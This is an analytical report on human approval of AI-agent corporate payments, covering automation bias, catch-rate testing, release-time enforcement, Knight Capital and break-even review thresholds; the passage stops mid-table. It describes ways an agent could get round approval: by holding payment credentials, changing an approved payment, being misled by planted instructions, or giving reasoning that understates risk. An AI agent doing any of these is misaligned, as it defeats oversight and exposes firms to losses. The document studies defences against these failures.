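People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

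Professionals show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists in 2013 by mixing mammograms with known results into the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When they read the same set of images in a separate session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

A 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock is closer to the case of the forged letter. Participants handled emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were malicious, and they detected a smaller share of the malicious ones when these were rarer. Better automatic filters can therefore make the people behind them less reliable by making bad items rarer. In the earlier example, 0.42 percent of the payments that passed the rules were bad, so approvers who had to review all of those payments would see a smaller share of bad items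 than any participant in the experiment did.

The size of the effect in payment approval is unknown. Volunteers in the experiments usually decided within seconds, while an approver may have minutes and a file of documents. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses. Later experiments with harder images found that the effect persisted even when people could make corrections. A company can at least let approvers withdraw an approval until the payment is released.

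### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not report and to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time.

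Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

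Incorrect AI advice can mislead even people trained in AI. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors had a diagnostic accuracy of 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received correct advice.

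In a 2025 study for the European Commission, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. They could overrule the AI, but their oversight failed to correct its bias, which is harder to spot in a single loan file than a wrong account number.

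In *Plan-Then-Execute*, also from 2025, Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people supervise language-model agents on everyday tasks, including credit card payments. Participants could change the agent's plan and step in while the agent carried it out. Their involvement helped in some cases, but they easily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible. A forged change of bank details also produces a plausible plan, because all the internal documents agree.

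People who supervise agents for long periods may get used to saying yes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Judging that would require knowing how many of the harmful requests users refused.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was concentrated in decision tasks. Adding AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

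The finding is a reason not to have a person repeat work that the model does better, such as reading invoice totals. It applies less to an approver who calls the supplier, because that person has evidence the model never received. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, but for a treasury, one $12 million fraud matters far more than a hundred delayed invoices.

### What makes approval effective

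A company can require a call to the supplier's old number before it approves any payment to a changed account. When two people must sign, they should check different evidence so that they don't share the same misunderstanding, as the three reviewers at Citibank did.

Time per payment limits what an approver can check. Someone who reviews 200 payments in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check with a telephone call takes 15 minutes, the same person can complete only 32. In practice, an approver who is sent 200 payments a day can check only what is on the screen. The company can give approvers more time by hiring more of them, which costs more, or by choosing which payments need a person.

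The approver's screen should make the unusual fact obvious. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends short requests that make the risk clear. It cites a Tencent programming agent that explains a complex command and its side effects in plain language before the user approves it. For the supplier payment, the screen might read "12 million dollars to an account this supplier has never used." A message that nearly 900 million dollars was about to leave the bank would probably have alerted the staff handling the Revlon loan.

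Ordinary software should produce such statements from the payment instruction and the account history. If the agent writes them, it may repeat its own misreading. IMDA also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

It also matters when approvers see the model's recommendation. IMDA suggests showing them extra information such as a confidence score, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a high score could discourage checking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. An approver could record whether they believe the new account is genuine, and on what evidence, before seeing the recommendation.

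According to the FSB's June draft, meaningful oversight requires people with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A junior employee may have the formal right to refuse a payment and still approve it because the finance director is waiting. Firms can protect approvers by letting them hold any payment without a manager's consent and by never penalizing them for a justified delay. The draft also suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

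Refusing a payment should take no more effort than approving it. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 participants, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A payment screen that offers one click to approve and a long form to refuse creates the same pressure to accept. For high-risk actions, IMDA proposes a written justification before either approving or rejecting, which avoids this imbalance.

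Payments also arrive when nobody is available. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if supervisors are unreachable, so the supplier payment would wait until morning. The approver also needs a way to reach staff at the bank handling the payment. When Bangladesh Bank's staff discovered the theft on a Saturday, they emailed an address that the New York Fed monitored only on weekdays. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders, a source told Das and Spicer.

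### Measuring the catch rate

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very low override rates and very short response times can be signs of rubber-stamping. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

Override rates and response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If only two payments in 1,000 are bad, a perfect approver will refuse 0.2 percent of all payments. An approver who refuses payments at random can have a higher override rate and be almost useless. Response times can mislead too, since someone may open a payment, answer emails for ten minutes and then approve it.

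Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. Pan works for MongoDB, a database company that sells software to firms that build agents. The most useful measure is the catch rate, the share of bad payments that the approver stops.

A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting realistic false payments in the approval queue and recording how many its approvers stop. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three approvers. Each reviews 1,000 real payments, two of which are bad, and 20 planted false ones.

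| Approver | Real payments refused | Real bad payments caught, of 2 | Planted errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors and wrongly refuses 0.5% of good payments | 7 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Refuses 2% of payments at random | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By override rate, the random approver looks like the most vigilant of the three. The planted errors reveal the difference.

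Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of an approver's catch rate. If the approver catches 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. After a year of 20 tests a month with the same result, the approver would have caught 216 of 240, and the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way.

The company should also report the results by type of error. Someone who catches all 15 duplicate invoices but none of the five forged letters changing a supplier's bank account catches 75 percent of the errors, yet would approve the 12 million dollar fraud. The tests therefore need to include forged letters that contradict nothing in the company's records. If the approver calls the supplier about one, the supplier can truthfully reply that it sent no such letter, so it doesn't have to pretend. The company should tell the supplier afterwards that the letter was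 part of a test.

Planted errors may also improve approvers' performance by making errors less rare. In the example, they raise the share of bad items from 0.2 to about 2.2 percent. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short training periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. The company must also have a hard block, outside the approver's control, that stops every test item from being paid even if the approver accepts it.

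### Enforcing approval at release

Careful approval does little good if the agent can release a payment without it or change the payment afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen when a person approves on one screen while the agent holds the credential needed to make the payment. A log entry recording someone's approval does not show which version of the payment they saw.

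They propose a design that checks the approval at the moment of release. Applied to a payment, it would work like this:

1. When the task begins, a separate program fixes the version of the approval policy that applies.
2. The approver sees a defined set of evidence, and the system stores an exact copy of it.
3. The system records the decision in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry includes the approver's identity, the time, the policy version and a hash of the payment instruction, a short code that changes if anyone alters the instruction.
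4. A release program, which alone holds the credential for sending payments, compares the pending payment with the ledger entry.
5. If the payment, the policy or the approval step does not match, the program blocks the release and sends the case back.

If the agent substitutes another account after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment is not sent. If the approver changes the amount, the ledger stores the original instruction, the change and the amended instruction, and the program may release only the amended one.

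If the payment system does not respond, the release program resends the request with the same unique key so that the payment system can detect the duplicate. This prevents a double payment only if the payment system supports such keys.

Human approval is an effective safeguard only if the agent has no other way to reach the money. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not solve this problem, and they note that many programming agents can reach their users' credentials. The FSB's draft suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value.

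The design allows a firm to reuse an earlier approval if the policy and relevant context are identical and the first approver's authority is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this on 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance. They also tested a rule that skipped human review for translations it classed as low risk. In roughly 63 percent of the additional cases that the rule skipped, the automatic decision differed from the human reviewer's. A company that exempts "routine" payments from review could make the same mistake, so it should compare the automatic decisions with reviewers' real ones before relying on the exemption.

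The evidence for the design is preliminary. A program that checks whether a workflow contains the required approval steps made no errors on 999 artificial workflows, but Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test it on payments or compare it with a working approval system. The design allows only one decision-maker per approval step, so a firm that requires two signatures on its largest payments would have to extend it.

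A valid approval, accurately recorded in the ledger, can still be a bad decision if the approver saw too little evidence. The approver of the 12 million dollar payment, for example, might have seen only an invoice and a matching supplier record. The company can prevent this by requiring a record of a telephone call as evidence and having the release program reject any approval without one. The telephone system should enter the number dialled in that record, because an approver in a hurry might call the number printed in the letter.

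## Arguments for removing the human approver, and the replies

### Speed

Some payments now move too fast for a bank employee to examine them, or for anyone to telephone the supplier, which takes several minutes. Under the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer in euros must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send such transfers since October 2025, when the industry also dropped its ceiling of 100,000 euros per transfer.

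Company treasuries have a similar problem at night. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for agents that work around the clock, paying service providers, moving idle balances and responding to margin calls (demands for more collateral). It also warns that a manipulated or misconfigured agent can move real assets just as quickly.

The ten-second rule leaves a company's approver time to review a payment, because the clock starts only when the bank receives the order. The company can take a day to approve the 12 million dollar payment and still send it as an instant transfer. Once the order arrives, the bank's software has to pass or refuse it without waiting for a person. But the regulation also requires banks to compare the payee's name with the account before the customer authorises the payment, when there is still time to act on a mismatch.

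Speed is a good argument for automating urgent payments to established accounts, but a poor one for automating the first payment to a new account. Most large payments can wait. If an invoice arrives 30 days before it is due, a four-hour approval does not make the payment late. A margin call may be due within an hour, and a company that misses it can lose its trading positions. The payment usually goes to an account the company has paid for years, so a false account number is unlikely. A company with urgent payments at night could instead employ an approver in another time zone.

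### Cost

Wei You Pan argued in The Business Times for measuring human oversight, but he also warns that approving too much by hand can cancel the savings from automation. He cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of an agent's variable running costs.

The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) and describes a customer-service agent in banking, not a payment agent. Model fees made up another 20 to 25 percent of variable costs, which exclude the computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If those fixed costs were half of the total, oversight would account for about 36 percent of it.

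McKinsey's other examples show that automation can save money while people stay involved. In an illustrative case of opening a bank account, the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review, which is different from abolishing review.

A related argument concerns scale. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB wrote in its June draft that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, so people cannot monitor every step as agents multiply. This is a strong reason to let software monitor the steps, but a weaker reason to remove the approver of a large payment, because the steps lead to one payment instruction, and a person can check its account number without reviewing the steps.

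For large payments, a human check costs little compared with the possible loss. If an approver costs $80 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $20. On payments of $12 million, the check pays for itself if it prevents one total loss in every 600,000 payments. On payments of $5,000, it would have to prevent one in every 250 payments. A company that makes 2,500 large payments a year would spend $50,000 a year checking them all.

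A delayed approval can cost more than the approver's labour. If the supplier offers a 2 percent discount for early payment, an approver who misses the deadline costs the company $240,000, as much as 12,000 of the approver's checks. The company can keep the approver and avoid most of these losses by putting invoices with discounts at the front of the queue.

### Consistency and insider fraud

People judge similar cases differently, while a fixed rule applies the same criteria to every payment. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks separately. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55 percent, while the company's executives had expected about 10 percent. An approver may also be stricter in the morning than before a holiday, or more lenient with a supplier he likes.

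A human approver may be influenced by personal debts or a wish to please a manager, while a fixed rule is not. Punjab National Bank, an Indian state-owned bank, also disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion in 2018. Indian investigators alleged that staff at a Mumbai branch had sent guarantees to other banks over SWIFT without recording them in the bank's main system. Software that blocked any message without a matching record would have made the scheme much harder.

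Fixed rules have these advantages, but a language model that judges payments can lack both, because its answers vary and planted instructions can mislead it. Even with fixed rules, anyone who can change the rules can commit insider fraud. A dishonest administrator who raises a limit for ten minutes can do more damage than a dishonest approver, so a company that removes its approvers needs two people to agree on each change to the limits and to the supplier record.

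Software also applies a faulty rule consistently, so its errors can come all at once. Suppose a company makes 40 large payments each working day, or 10,000 a year. If its approvers wrongly approve one payment in 1,000 at random, about ten payments go wrong each year. Now suppose software replaces them and makes no errors, except that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that misdirects all of that day's payments. The average is still ten wrong payments a year, but they come as 40 on a single day about once every four years. At $12 million each, the company would lose $480 million in a day, which it may not survive.

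One argument for software is that a company can correct a faulty rule once for all later payments, whereas it has to retrain approvers one by one and train replacements when they leave. This benefit depends on catching the fault before it has affected many payments. An hourly cap on the total the system can release would help, if the cap runs on separate software.

### Empty approval

Some critics of human oversight argue that an approver who always agrees does nothing except take the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies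 lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

The financial industry makes a milder version of the argument. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, told the FSB that it should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists (GFMA, 2026). The association objected to manual reviews that add no value for lower-risk uses and internal productivity tools, but it did not ask to remove the approver for large payments.

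Experiments give the critics good reason to doubt that approvers catch most errors. But even a poor approver can be worth paying. If 2,500 large payments a year include five bad ones, an approver who catches one bad payment in 20 will stop one every four years on average. At $12 million per payment, that is worth $3 million a year, while the checks cost $50,000.

The calculation assumes that nobody else becomes less careful because the approver is there. Suppose the clerk who enters payments catches 90 percent of bad ones when working alone, but only 80 percent when someone else will check them. If the approver catches 5 percent of the rest, 19 percent of bad payments get through, compared with 10 percent when there is no approver. An approval step that catches little can therefore be worse than none. To find out whether it is, a company has to plant false invoices at the start of the process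 and compare how many get through with and without the approval step, because testing the approver alone would not show the effect on the clerk.

If the test shows that approval is empty, the company can still repair it, for instance by requiring a call to the supplier's old number. Green proposed that institutions justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt it, rather than simply drop oversight. Pan accepts that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. Removing the approver would also not solve the problem of blame, because the person who set the limits could become the next crumple zone.

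### The precedent of securities trading

American brokers send share orders to exchanges without a person approving each one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows this under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. Supporters of automated payments can point to this practice as a working model in which people set the limits and software enforces them.

The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order automatically if:

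- it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size is outside set bounds, alone or together with other recent orders;
- it appears to duplicate another order;
- the law or the broker's own restrictions bar the customer from trading that security.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot adjust them. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The text does not require a person to approve individual orders.

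*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) supports the emphasis on outside controls. Over six months of trading with real capital on two systems, the controls around the language-model agents affected their behaviour more than the models' reasoning did. A slider fixed how much the agents borrowed, although market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, and a single combination of settings accounted for 62 percent of forced liquidations. Simple preset exit orders did better than every policy that left the timing to an agent's discretion. Although good controls therefore improve an automated system, badly chosen ones can cause most of its losses.

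### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, when the market access rule was already in force, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an old program called Power Peg. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

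Knight's Power Peg program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and counted the shares traded, so that it would stop once an order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the program. In July 2012 Knight installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers because a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once started Power Peg.

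When trading opened on 1 August, the signal restarted the old program on the eighth server. The program no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short $3.15 billion of others.

People had several chances to stop Knight's faulty trading. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software that sent orders. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started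 the faulty Power Peg code on those as well.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

An approver for each customer order would not have helped Knight, because all 212 orders were genuine and the fault came afterwards. A payment system could fail in the same way if it sent an approved payment repeatedly. Knight's loss is therefore evidence for hard blocks at the point of release and for having a second person check each software change, and against relying on supervisors to stop a fast system once it has started.

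### How far the comparison holds

Most of the controls in the market access rule would suit payments. A company can cap the total it pays in a day, refuse duplicates and prevent the agent from changing the limits. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A treasury could have an equivalent control that compares the payments it releases with the invoices it has accepted.

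The comparison is weaker for losses and for the other party's identity, as the table shows.

| | Share order on an exchange | Payment to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm receives | Shares it can sell again | Release from a debt, or nothing if the account is false |
| Identity of the other party | Rarely matters, because a clearing house stands between buyer and seller | Determines whether the payment is correct |
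| Outside check on the details | The current market price | None for a new account number until someone confirms it |
| Ways to undo a mistake | Sell the shares; exchanges cancel some obvious errors | Ask for the money back, or sue |

Knight lost $460 million on $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or about 7 percent. At that rate, a $12 million trading error costs about $830,000, while a $12 million payment to a fraudster or the wrong account can cost the full amount. A limit that keeps a trading mistake affordable is therefore too high for payments to outsiders.

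Pre-trade limits also control how much a firm trades, and a broker can tell from the order itself whether it exceeds them. With the supplier's new account number, the amount and the payee's name are correct, so only an outside source can reveal the fraud. Pre-trade limits are a more convincing precedent for transfers between a company's own accounts, where the company knows every account and can move the money back.

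### An AI agent as cash manager

Some supporters of automation argue that AI agents are already competent enough to handle large payments. Their best evidence is Aldasoro and Desai's 2025 BIS working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, which is the source of the cash-management results that Davidovic and Tourpe cite. Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT's o3 reasoning model written descriptions of a bank's cash position and asked what it would do. The model received no details of any particular payment system.

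In the first scenario, the bank has $10 and two waiting payments of $1 each, and an urgent payment of $10 may arrive in the next period. In all ten runs, the agent held back both small payments to keep the full $10 available. When Aldasoro and Desai specified the chance of the urgent payment and lowered it from 50 percent to 0.5 percent, the agent's answer did not change. At 0.1 percent, it held back both payments in seven of ten runs. Scaling the amounts up to $1 billion made no difference.

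The second scenario adds possible income. The bank has $10, payments of $1 and $2 waiting to be sent, a 90 percent chance of receiving $2, and a 50 percent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. In nine runs out of ten, the agent sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one. Aldasoro and Desai say this was not fully optimal. Whichever payment the bank sends, it will run short only if the income fails to arrive and the urgent payment comes due, about a 5 percent chance if the two events are independent. Holding the $2 payment instead of the $1 payment did not make a shortfall less likely, although it would have made one $1 smaller.

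In the third scenario, the agent had to decide how much cash to set aside at a cost of 1.5 percent. It could expect two incoming payments of $5, each 99 percent likely, and had to prepare for a $5 payment followed by a likely urgent payment of $10. It set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the others.

Setting aside $5 was sensible, but the agent's explanation understated the risk. The bank could not make the urgent payment in full if either incoming payment failed, and the probability of that is about 1.8 percent. The summary of the agent's reasoning covered only the case in which both failed and gave the risk as 0.045 percent. An approver who relied on it would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 40.

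Finally, Aldasoro and Desai had an agent complete an online form of multiple-choice questions on its own. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several transfers of $50 million from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag them, and it tended to ask for a person. This is good judgment, but it relies on the human approver that full automation would remove. The unusual amount was also obvious in the questions, whereas the amount in the $12 million case with the forged letter looks normal.

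The experiment did not test whether the model can run a treasury for months or cope with other banks' agents. Ten identical answers are also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that deviates in a quarter of runs would still produce them about 6 percent of the time.

Aldasoro and Desai classify the agent mainly as an assistant, the second of five levels of autonomy, and recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions. In *From prompts to payments*, they advise starting with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments. In the journal version, they conclude only that such models "may assist" with routine decisions.

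### How many error-free payments are enough?

A company could address doubts about the AI's competence by running it and counting its errors. The strongest quantitative objection to removing the approver is that this takes a very long time for large payments.

Let p be the probability that the system releases a wrong payment. If errors are independent, the chance of n payments with no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

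(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 payments without an error. The table is based on an assumed 50,000 payments a year, or 200 each working day.

| Payments with no error | Time needed | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 working days | 1 in 133 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 working days | 1 in 833 |
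| 50,000 | 1 year | 1 in 16,667 |
| 300,000 | 6 years | 1 in 100,000 |

Few companies make 50,000 high-value payments a year. A company that makes 2,500 a year would need 120 years to make enough of them. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of payments, so the company would need roughly 470,000 payments in total.

The formula also implies that a year without errors proves little, however many payments the company makes. If it makes n payments again the next year, an error rate at the bound of 3/n would produce an average of three wrong payments. If each is worth $12 million, the company could expect to lose $36 million.

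Defenders of automation can fairly reply that no human approver has met this standard either. A company should compare the automated system with the same system plus an approver, not with perfection. But it then has to measure what the approver adds, and a year of ordinary payments contains too few bad ones to do that precisely.

### What simulation and near misses add

Planted errors can shorten the wait, because most real payments are good and reveal little about how the system handles bad ones. Suppose two in every 1,000 proposed payments are bad. To keep wrong releases below 1 in 100,000, the system must miss fewer than 0.5 percent of the bad payments. Stopping 600 planted bad payments without a miss would be enough to show this under the 3/n formula, and the test might take weeks instead of years.

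The result depends on how closely the planted payments resemble real fraud. Catching 600 crude forgeries is weak evidence that the system would catch a skilled one, and no test can include a method nobody has thought of. If attackers learn that the human approver is gone and send five times as many forged invoices, the rate of wrong releases could also rise fivefold, even if the system misses the same share. The company needs a separate test for errors the system introduces into good payments, such as paying the wrong subsidiary.

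Near misses, in which a later check stops a wrong payment, are more common than losses and so provide evidence sooner. If an agent proposes 50 wrong payments among 50,000 and later checks stop 99 percent of wrong payments, the estimated rate of wrong releases is 1 in 100,000. This estimate is valid only if the later checks are no more likely to miss the agent's wrong payments than other wrong payments, and errors are often correlated. Near-miss records also leave out wrong payments that nobody noticed.

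A near miss is most useful if the company looks for its general cause. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data after an exercise. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### When a change resets the count

The 300,000 payments have to come from the same system, but according to McKinsey, firms often need to adjust agents in use every couple of days as models, software and business requirements change. At 200 payments a day, each version would handle about 400 payments, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 1 in 133 even if none contained an error.

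A company should restart the count after any change that could affect which payments the system releases. That includes a new model, different instructions or tools, and new limits, but not cosmetic changes to the approval screen. The company may not know about every change, because it usually rents its model from an outside provider. GFMA wants the FSB to encourage providers to disclose material changes promptly.

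Replaying old payments through the new version can preserve part of the count. Suppose the old version released 300,000 payments without an error, and the new version makes the same decision on all of them. The probability that the two versions differ on a payment of this kind is also below 1 in 100,000. Adding the two bounds gives an error rate of at most 2 in 100,000 for the new version, with at least 90 percent confidence. The estimate does not cover new kinds of payment, or changes in how the agent responds to a refusal.

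A company can also separate the part that releases money from the parts that change. If the release rules stay fixed while the agent improves, their record remains relevant, as long as the new agent proposes similar payments. Even unchanged code needs a new test if something it depends on has changed. Power Peg's record from before 2003 did not predict its behavior in 2012, because Knight had since removed the function that made it stop.

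## Deciding which payments need a person

Few companies make enough large payments to prove that software can safely approve them all, and few can afford to have a person review every payment. A company therefore has to choose which payments need a human approver. It can start by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The break-even amount

Four quantities determine whether a review is worthwhile:

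- k, the cost of the review, including the cost of delay
- p, the chance that a payment is wrong even though it passed the automatic checks
- c, the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches
- s, the share of the money that the company cannot recover after a wrong payment

For a payment of amount A, a review prevents an average loss of p × c × s × A. This is more than the review costs when A is greater than:

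A* = k / (p c s)

Suppose a review costs $40, of which $20 is labour and $20 is delay. One payment in 20,000 is wrong after the automatic checks, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and the company loses 80 percent of the money in any wrong payment it misses. Review then breaks even at a payment of $2 million. This threshold rises to $10 million if the reviewer catches only 10 percent of wrong payments. It falls to $200,000 if the reviewer still catches half but one payment in 2,000 is wrong. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any company's records.

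Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derive a simpler rule in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. A bank should treat a transfer as fraudulent when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of a check divided by the amount of the transfer. In their example, a transfer of 1,000 euros has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, and a check costs 10 euros. Letting the transfer through would cost the bank 100 euros on average, so the bank should check it even though it is probably genuine. The rule assumes that a check always stops the fraud and that the bank would otherwise lose the full amount. Under these assumptions, c and s both equal 1, and the break-even amount in the earlier example would be $800,000.

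Under the formula, a company with poor reviewers should review fewer payments, but it may do better to improve the reviews. Suppose a quick look at the screen costs $10 and catches 10 percent of wrong payments, while a check by telephone costs $40 and catches 50 percent. The quick look saves more than it costs on payments above $2.5 million, and the telephone check does so above $2 million. The telephone check is the better choice for any payment above $2 million.

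Delay can cost more on larger payments. If reviews make the company miss a 2 percent early-payment discount on one payment in 1,000, the delays cost an average of 0.002 percent of the amount. A review in the example saves the same percentage, so reviews would not pay for themselves on payments of any size until the company fixed the delays.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats a loss of $12 million as 12 times as bad as a loss of $1 million. For a company with $15 million in cash, the larger loss could be far worse than that, because the company might then be unable to pay wages. If bankruptcy would destroy a business worth $100 million, the relevant loss is $100 million, and reviewing the $12 million payment saves an average of $2,500 instead of $240. The company should require a person for any payment above a fixed share of its cash, whatever the formula gives. Certavixx Technologies'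 *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB from a Dubai company that sells AI assurance, suggests that boards ask how much a single agent failure could cost before anyone intervened.

Applying the formula to each payment separately can also miss a fault that affects many together. Suppose a company sends 100 payments of $1 million in a batch, and there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that a software fault misdirects all of them. Every payment is below the $2 million threshold. Reviewing them separately would cost $4,000 and save $2,000 on average. But a single $40 check of the batch would save the same $2,000 if it caught half of such faults. The company should apply the formula to whole batches as well.

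Certavixx Technologies warns that a defect or update from a shared AI supplier could change what agents do at several financial firms before supervisors notice. A company cannot estimate this risk from its own payment records.

Fraudsters who know the threshold can change p, the probability that a payment is wrong. Suppose a fraudster can send one false invoice, and the automatic checks are equally likely to pass it whatever its size. If he asks for just under $2 million, he avoids the approver. If he asks for $12 million and the approver catches half of wrong payments, he gets $6 million on average, so he still gains by asking for more. He does better below the threshold only if the approver catches more than about 83 percent of wrong payments. Good approvers can therefore push fraud into the payments that nobody reviews, and past records would then understate the risk of those payments.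 A lower threshold would move the problem to smaller payments, so the company should also review some of them at random.

Few companies have measured these inputs. Suppose a company knows only that p is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, c is between 0.2 and 0.8, and s is between 0.5 and 1. With a review cost of $40, the break-even amount could be anywhere from $250,000 to $20 million. The company can narrow the range for c by planting errors, but p is harder to measure because wrong payments are rare. It should start near the low end of the break-even range, since reviewing 2,500 extra payments a year would cost $100,000, far less than one lost payment of $12 million.

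A fraud model can estimate p for each payment, but Höppner and colleagues point out that its scores must be calibrated probabilities. If a model gives 10,000 payments a score of 0.01, about 100 of them should be fraudulent. A score that only ranks payments by suspicion cannot be used in the formula.

### Triggers other than amount

A trigger is any condition that sends a payment to a person for review. The executives interviewed in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* named unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as triggers alongside payment size. The FSB's final guidance also calls for risk-based triggers, according to CNA.

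The formula shows why a $50,000 payment may need a person when a $1 million payment does not. With the earlier values for k, c and s, the break-even amount is $100 divided by p. The table uses invented values of p.

| Situation | Chance that the payment is wrong | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
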